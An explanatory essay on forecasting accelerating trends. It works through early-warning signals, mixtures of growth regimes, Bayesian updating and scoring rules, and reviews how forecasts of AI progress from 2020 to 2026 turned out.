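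Such a date is very sensitive to errors in the variance. In their model, the speed of recovery is proportional to the square root of the time left, and the variance is inversely proportional to that speed. If the tipping point is in 2057, a variance that began rising in 1924 should have reached 1.9 times its original value by 2020. If the measured figure of 1.9 is 20 percent too high, so that the true one is about 1.6, the date moves to 2084. If it is 20 percent too low, the date moves to 2041. (The Ditlevsens fitted the whole record, so this is only a rough guide to their margin of error.)

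Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) replied in *Uncertainties Too Large to Predict Tipping Times of Major Earth System Components from Historical Data*. They objected to the assumption that past changes would continue into the future, and doubted that one temperature series could represent the whole circulation. They also worried about the data, because ships took few measurements in the early decades and researchers filled the gaps with statistical methods, which can change the variance even if the ocean behaves as before. When Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the method to different temperature records and regions, the forecast dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

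The reply does not show that the circulation is stable. If variance rises in several independent records, a forecaster can still take that as a reason to think a shift more likely. Forecasting a date also requires assuming that the system will keep losing stability at the same pace until it tips, and a record from before the shift can't test that assumption.

Early-warning signals would seldom help with technology. A record such as the matrix bound has no equilibrium to return to, and a new method can arrive without any change in how the old one behaves.

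### Measures that move earlier

A forecaster can sometimes find another measure that moves before the main one does. Suppose a system must get all 50 steps of a task right. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^50. In the table, the error rate per step halves every year.

| Year | Error rate per step | Success on the whole task | Expected successes in 100 attempts |
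|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.0014% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5% | 7.7% | 8 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 28% | 28 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 53% | 53 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 73% | 73 |

Someone who ran only the full task 100 times a year would almost certainly see no successes in year 0 and would have a 60 percent chance of seeing none in year 1. The rise to 53 percent by year 4 would then look sudden. But the error rate per step falls by the same proportion each year, and a forecaster who measured it in the first two years could have predicted the rest. The success rate doesn't accelerate in the strict sense either, since it grows about 360-fold in the first year and less than fourfold in the third. The change looks sudden because the test can't detect the fastest growth.

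Another approach is to keep the full task and make many more attempts. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Shengding Hu and colleagues had small language models try each problem until they succeeded, then estimated the success rate from the number of attempts. Measured this way, models that seemed to have no ability on ordinary tests improved steadily with size. Hu and colleagues used the smaller models' results to predict a larger model's score on programming problems to within 0.05 percent before training it. In the example above, though, one success in year 0 would take about 70,000 attempts, and the method requires a way to check every answer with little effort.

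On one task, success also rose faster than the researchers' standard formula allowed. So a finer measure can show that improvement began earlier without making later improvement easy to predict.

An average over steps can also mislead. If a system always gets the first 49 steps of a 50-step task right and always fails the last, its average success per step is 98 percent. The formula, which multiplies that average across all 50 steps, would predict that the system completes 36 percent of tasks, but it completes none. Before trusting such a measure, a forecaster should check the hardest steps separately and see whether the formula predicted success correctly on shorter tasks.

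### Abilities that nobody had named in advance

The example works because the forecaster already knows the task and its number of steps. OpenAI's pretraining loss, which fell unusually fast in 2026, is a measure that might move early for AI abilities in general. OpenAI has tracked loss for years and describes what its models could do at different levels:

| Loss | What appeared |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
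| About 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |

OpenAI says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. The list therefore describes the past, and a forecaster who knew in 2023 how the loss would change still couldn't have predicted when AI would start solving open problems. The forecaster would also have needed to know how a given loss translates into success at mathematical research, as the formula p^50 translates success on steps into success on a task.

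The measure can also miss a change altogether. OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its loss, so the loss did not reflect the faster progress on tests in 2024.

OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but it doesn't know which ones and may not be testing for them yet. This is a sensible reason to prepare for surprises, but it is hard to test as a forecast because almost any impressive new ability would seem to confirm it. Forecasters could make it testable by choosing several tasks on which current models nearly always fail, measuring the success rate at each level of loss, and predicting the loss at which it will reach 50 percent. The forecast would still cover only the abilities they thought to include.

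Outsiders could not have used the loss to forecast the October results in any case, because OpenAI did not publish its figures until 22 November, almost seven weeks after the matrix bound fell.

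## Assigning probabilities when the regime is unclear

Forecasters seldom have inside information of this kind when they have to give a number, but they can still list the regimes that might hold and assign each a probability. A regime is a period in which one growth law, with fixed parameters, describes the series. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extends METR's series to 2030 under two regimes, with doubling times of 7 months and 4 months. A forecaster who considers only one of these doubling times could be wrong by a factor of 86 after five years.

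### One forecast from three regimes

Suppose a quantity has been doubling every six months. A forecaster assigns a 60 percent probability to that pace continuing, 25 percent to doubling every three months, and 15 percent to doubling every twelve months. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that whichever regime holds starts now and lasts two years.

| Doubling time | Probability | Growth in two years | Contribution to the mean |
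|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 60% | 16-fold | 9.6 |
| 3 months | 25% | 256-fold | 64.0 |
| 12 months | 15% | 4-fold | 0.6 |

The median forecast is 16-fold growth and the mean is 74-fold. The fast regime accounts for 86 percent of the mean, although it has only a quarter of the probability. Somebody whose costs rise in proportion to the quantity, such as a firm that pays for each unit of storage, needs the mean to set a budget, while somebody who wants to know what will probably happen needs the median. It is better to publish the whole table, because readers can't learn from either figure that there is a 25 percent chance of growth above 100-fold.

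Forecasters often try to shorten such a table by averaging the growth rates. The three regimes have 2, 4 and 1 doublings a year, which average 2.35 with these weights, or 26-fold growth in two years. Averaging the doubling times instead gives 6.15 months, or 15-fold growth. The first average implies that growth will speed up, and the second that it will slow down slightly. Both give far less growth than the mean of 74-fold, because growth compounds and extra doublings in the fast regime add far more than the same number of missing doublings takes away in the slow one.

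The mean also accelerates, even though no single regime does. It grows at 2.35 doublings a year at the start but averages 3.6 a year over five years, because the fast regime makes up a growing share of the mean. This is Hanson's sum of exponentials again, applied to possible futures instead of parts of an economy. A reader who sees only a chart of the mean could mistake it for a prediction that growth will keep speeding up.

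A real forecast would also give each regime a range of growth rates and starting dates. If the fast regime begins a year from now, for example, two-year growth is 64-fold instead of 256-fold.

### Updating after a tripling

Six months later the quantity has tripled. Measurements of its growth are typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the relative probability of this reading under a regime that predicts m-fold growth is

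exp(−½·(ln(3/m) / ln 1.5)²).

The forecaster multiplies each regime's weight by this number and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

| Doubling time | Predicted growth in six months | Relative probability of a tripling | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2-fold | 0.61 | 60% | 62% |
| 3 months | 4-fold | 0.78 | 25% | 33% |
| 12 months | 1.4-fold | 0.18 | 15% | 5% |

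A tripling is weak evidence of acceleration and raises the probability of the fast regime only to 33 percent. On a logarithmic scale, a tripling is slightly closer to the quadrupling expected under the fast regime than to the doubling expected under steady growth, so it is 1.28 times as likely under the fast regime as under the steady one. It mostly lowers the probability of the slow regime, and it slightly raises that of the steady regime.

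If the quantity triples again in the next six months, with an independent error, the weights become 59, 40 and 1 percent. The fast regime would become more likely than the steady one only after four triplings in a row, which would take two years. A fourfold increase in the first reading would alone have raised the fast regime's weight to 63 percent.

The forecaster has to know what kind of error the measurements contain. The calculation above assumes a separate error in each half-year's growth, as happens when shocks accumulate. If instead the starting level is known exactly and each later reading of the level has its own error, the probability of the fast regime rises to 59 percent instead of 40. The second reading shows ninefold growth in a year, where the steady regime predicts fourfold growth and the fast regime predicts 16-fold. But if the same faulty test produced both readings, the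 second may add almost no evidence.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described how he came to expect faster AI progress. Two new models had done significantly better than he expected. This alone did not change his forecast much, since some models are bound to be large jumps. When the next model also beat his expectations, he treated the run of surprises as one of the main reasons for his update.

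### Where the starting weights come from

The 25 percent on the fast regime should come from a base rate, adjusted for any mechanism that might cause acceleration. How far to adjust depends on how well the evidence supports each link in the mechanism:

P(acceleration) = P(all links hold) × P(acceleration if they hold) + P(some link fails) × base rate.

Suppose comparable series sped up in 2 percent of two-year periods, close to the rate for the information technology measures. The mechanism has three links, with probabilities of 80, 75 and 50 percent, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all three hold is therefore 30 percent. If acceleration follows within two years 80 percent of the time when they all hold, and 2 percent of the time otherwise, the overall probability of acceleration is 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.02, or about 25 percent.

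| Support for the three links | All three hold | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Measured well: 95 percent each | 86% | 69% |
| Mixed: 80, 75 and 50 percent | 30% | 25% |
| A plausible story: 30 percent each | 3% | 4% |

A mechanism that nobody has measured should barely change the base rate. Partial evidence justifies a moderate adjustment. According to Infobae, METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months. But METR was not confident in that conclusion, and its understanding of these limits had changed several times during its assessment. A forecaster might reasonably put the probability that these limits won't hold Anthropic back at 70 percent, but hardly at 95 percent.

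If recent fast growth is one of the reasons for believing in the mechanism, the forecaster should not use that growth again to update the probabilities of the regimes. The 15 percent probability of the slow regime needs separate evidence, such as how often comparable trends have slowed.

People who do all this carefully will still arrive at different weights. The next table varies the starting weight on the fast regime and adjusts the weight on the steady regime to offset each change.

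| Starting weight on the fast regime | Median growth, two years | Mean growth, two years | Weight after one tripling | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16-fold | 38-fold | 14% | 18% |
| 25% | 16-fold | 74-fold | 33% | 40% |
| 40% | 16-fold | 110-fold | 51% | 59% |

The median doesn't change, while the mean nearly triples. Two forecasters who begin at 10 and 40 percent are further apart after a year of identical data, because the readings are too noisy to settle their disagreement. The mean is even more sensitive to the speed of the fast regime. If its doubling time were two months instead of three, growth in that regime would be 4,096-fold and the mean would rise from 74 to more than 1,000.

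### Leaving room for regimes nobody has listed

The quantity may be following none of the three regimes. A forecaster can allow for this by reserving, say, 10 percent for "something else" and reducing the other weights so that the total stays at 100 percent. To update that 10 percent, the forecaster needs a prediction for "something else" too, which should be vague. In this example, six-month growth is equally likely to fall anywhere between none and 16-fold on a logarithmic scale.

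After the first tripling, the reserve falls to 6 percent because the listed regimes fit such a noisy reading well enough. If the typical error were a factor of 1.1 instead of 1.5, a tripling would be more than four typical errors above the steady regime's prediction and three below the fast regime's, and the reserve would rise to 78 percent. Without a reserve, the same calculation would put 97 percent on the fast regime, even though it fits badly, because the others fit worse.

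Tripling every six months means doubling every 3.8 months, so the forecaster could now add that rate as a fourth regime. Only later readings can test the new regime's predictions, because the current reading is the reason for adding it.

A surprising result should also lower a forecaster's trust in the model that gave it a low probability. TheZvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had given about a 4 percent chance to AI progress accelerating as it did in 2026. Outcomes with a 4 percent probability should happen one time in 25, so this alone does not prove that his model was wrong. But suppose a forecaster had given a 10 percent chance to the model being wrong, and thought the acceleration would be 40 percent likely if it was. After seeing the acceleration, that forecaster should raise the chance that the model is wrong to 53 percent.

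### Scoring a forecast

The logarithmic score is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better. If growth accelerates, a forecaster who gave it 25 percent scores 1.39 and one who gave it 10 percent scores 2.30. If it doesn't, they score 0.29 and 0.11. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 25 percent expects to score 0.56 by reporting 25 percent, 0.65 by reporting 10 percent and 0.69 by reporting 50 percent.

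This score ignores near misses. Taken literally, the three-regime forecast gives no probability to 32-fold growth, so that outcome would bring an infinite penalty, just as a fall to zero would. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives credit for being close:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability that the result is at most x, and H(x) is 0 below the actual result and 1 from there up. For a forecast that names a single value, the CRPS is just its distance from the result. The table measures growth in doublings and compares the three-regime forecast with two single values, the median and the figure from the averaged growth rate.

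| Growth in two years | Three regimes | 16-fold only | 26-fold only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 16-fold | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 256-fold | 2.3 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Average, using the 15, 60 and 25 percent weights | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The mixture scores best on average if its weights are right, even though the simple 16-fold forecast scores better in the most likely case. Measuring growth in doublings matters when combining many scores, because on a linear scale the few cases of very fast growth would outweigh all the others.

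A single result is weak evidence of who forecasts well. Suppose one forecaster gives an acceleration a 25 percent chance and another gives it 10 percent, and exactly one of them has the right probability, with each equally likely to be the one. If the trend accelerates, the chance that the first forecaster is right rises to 71 percent, but if it doesn't, the chance that the second is right rises only to 55 percent. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 between them would take roughly 30 to 40 independent questions, and few fields have that many. An acceleration also gives the best score to whoever was most certain of it, even if their reasons were poor.

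### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 people answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some were experts on the subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI systems achieved on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

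| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. The four results all depended on the progress of language models, so they are closer to a single event than to four independent ones. They therefore favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by less than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that would apply if they were independent. Across all the resolved questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

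Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend.

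Forecasts for 2025 were better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey of more than 400 participants, whose median forecasts were about right on AI tests, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Some of the project's staff had expected faster progress on certain tests than occurred. People who expected AI to surpass humans at every mental task by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later, so a year of results gave little reason to trust either group's long-run view. In the 2022 tournament, too, there was almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks.

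The most direct forecast of acceleration comes from a small pilot study that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* defines progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which is three times the earlier pace.

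The median probability was 20 percent among eight AI forecasting experts and 8 percent among ten superforecasters. METR also asked for their forecasts if AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' rose only to 20.5. Beating people at day-long research tasks would have changed neither group's view much, because many participants expected that by 2027 anyway, and a result people expect in every regime cannot help them tell which regime they are in.

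Nobody can score these forecasts yet, because the last two-year period that counts begins at the start of 2027. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but that is a smaller increase than the one being forecast, and it applies to one company and a different measure. The medians are only a rough guide to informed opinion in 2025, because there were 18 participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

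### Expectations for 2026

Most published expectations for 2026 now look too low. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast the longest time horizon at 50 percent success that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours, as she recounts in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). She started from the long-run trend, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised the figure because the recent pace might be faster.

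Cotra's forecast was an informal mixture of regimes. The record time horizon was about five hours in late November 2025. On METR's figures from before its January revision, it would reach about 21 hours by the end of 2026 at the doubling time since 2019, 27 hours at the one since 2023, and 64 hours at the one since 2024. Her range therefore implied less than a 20 percent chance that the fastest pace would continue. Within weeks, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours. It may never be possible to score the original forecast exactly, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

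A larger panel was even more cautious. In April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters gave median forecasts of 3.4 and 3.5 hours for the longest 80 percent horizon by the end of the year, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about 216 days, slower than METR's long-run trend of 196. Before the survey had closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes. (Naam gives a rounder figure of 4 hours for the same model.)

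Greenblatt's estimate shows that careful reasoning can still give a low answer. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written at the start of April, he judged that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic work as if they were 1.6 times as fast. He thought overall AI progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is just part of the labour, research also needs computing power for experiments, and better algorithms are only part of progress. TheZvi reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

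METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. If AI caused 80 percent of that increase, AI alone raised the pace about 1.8-fold. But at the low end of METR's range, the pace rose only 1.3-fold, and 80 percent of that increase is a 1.24-fold speed-up, which is within Greenblatt's forecast range for the year. The forecast probably did miss, but the size of the miss is very uncertain.

### Whether the errors ran in one direction

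On AI tests, the errors in 2022 and 2026 were mostly underestimates. A more ambitious forecast from 2020 also underestimated progress. In it, Cotra estimated when AI would match human abilities by comparing growth in effective computing power with the amount such a system might need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of the premises held up, but that the central date, in the 2050s, was about twenty years too late.

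Other forecasts erred in the opposite direction. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) noted that the year's progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but had included no very large jumps, such as a jump to a time horizon of eight hours. In February 2026, the *AI 2027* team judged that progress had been about two thirds as fast as in their scenario, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI could do inside companies by a factor of more than 100.

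The same team's dates have moved both ways. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that Kokotajlo said in late 2025 that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than the scenario. In spring 2026 the team moved its dates earlier, and in the middle of the year it changed them little, according to AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). After METR's November assessment, Lifland's median for an AI system that could take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027.

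The record supports giving fast progress on AI tests a higher probability than most panels have given it, but not raising the probability of acceleration in every field. The same forecasters were far too optimistic about carbon capture, and AI test scores can rise much faster than work inside companies improves. The AI results also overlap so much that they amount to a handful of independent cases at most.

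### The cost of being late or early

A large loss from being unprepared justifies preparing at a lower probability, but it doesn't make acceleration more likely. Suppose the quantity in the example is demand for an online service, and preparing for the fast regime costs $10 million. Preparing is worthwhile when the probability of the fast regime is higher than that cost divided by the loss that preparation would prevent. A bank that would lose $100 million should prepare at any probability above 10 percent, while a games company that would lose $20 million should wait until the probability passes 50 percent.

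After the first tripling, the bank and the games company should both use the same probability, 33 percent. At that probability, only the bank should prepare. If the forecaster says 60 percent instead because being late would be a disaster for the bank, the bank still prepares, but the games company now spends $10 million to avoid a loss whose expected value, at 33 percent, is $6.6 million.

Preparing too early also costs money. If the preparations last only a year, a bank that renews them for ten years before demand speeds up will have spent $100 million, as much as the loss it wanted to avoid. If either company can wait six months at little risk, it can get a second reading before acting.

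The loss is often harder to estimate than the probability. In METR's pilot study, the experts gave a median chance of more than 18 percent to each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters gave each less than 0.5 percent, and the gap remained large even when both groups assumed a threefold acceleration. People who agree on the chance of acceleration can therefore still disagree about what to do.

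Strong language makes these two judgements hard to separate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people within six months. Some readers will take that to mean 5 percent and others 40. Even a 5 percent chance of a loss that large could justify expensive precautions, but a planner needs the number to decide which ones. Nobody can score the phrase for accuracy afterwards, either.

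When the regime is unclear, a plan also has to work in more than one regime. TheZvi argues that a plan for AI is bad if it needs more time than a fast regime would leave, or if it assumes that everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. In the online service example, the bank could rent extra capacity for the next six months and sign a longer contract only if demand triples again.
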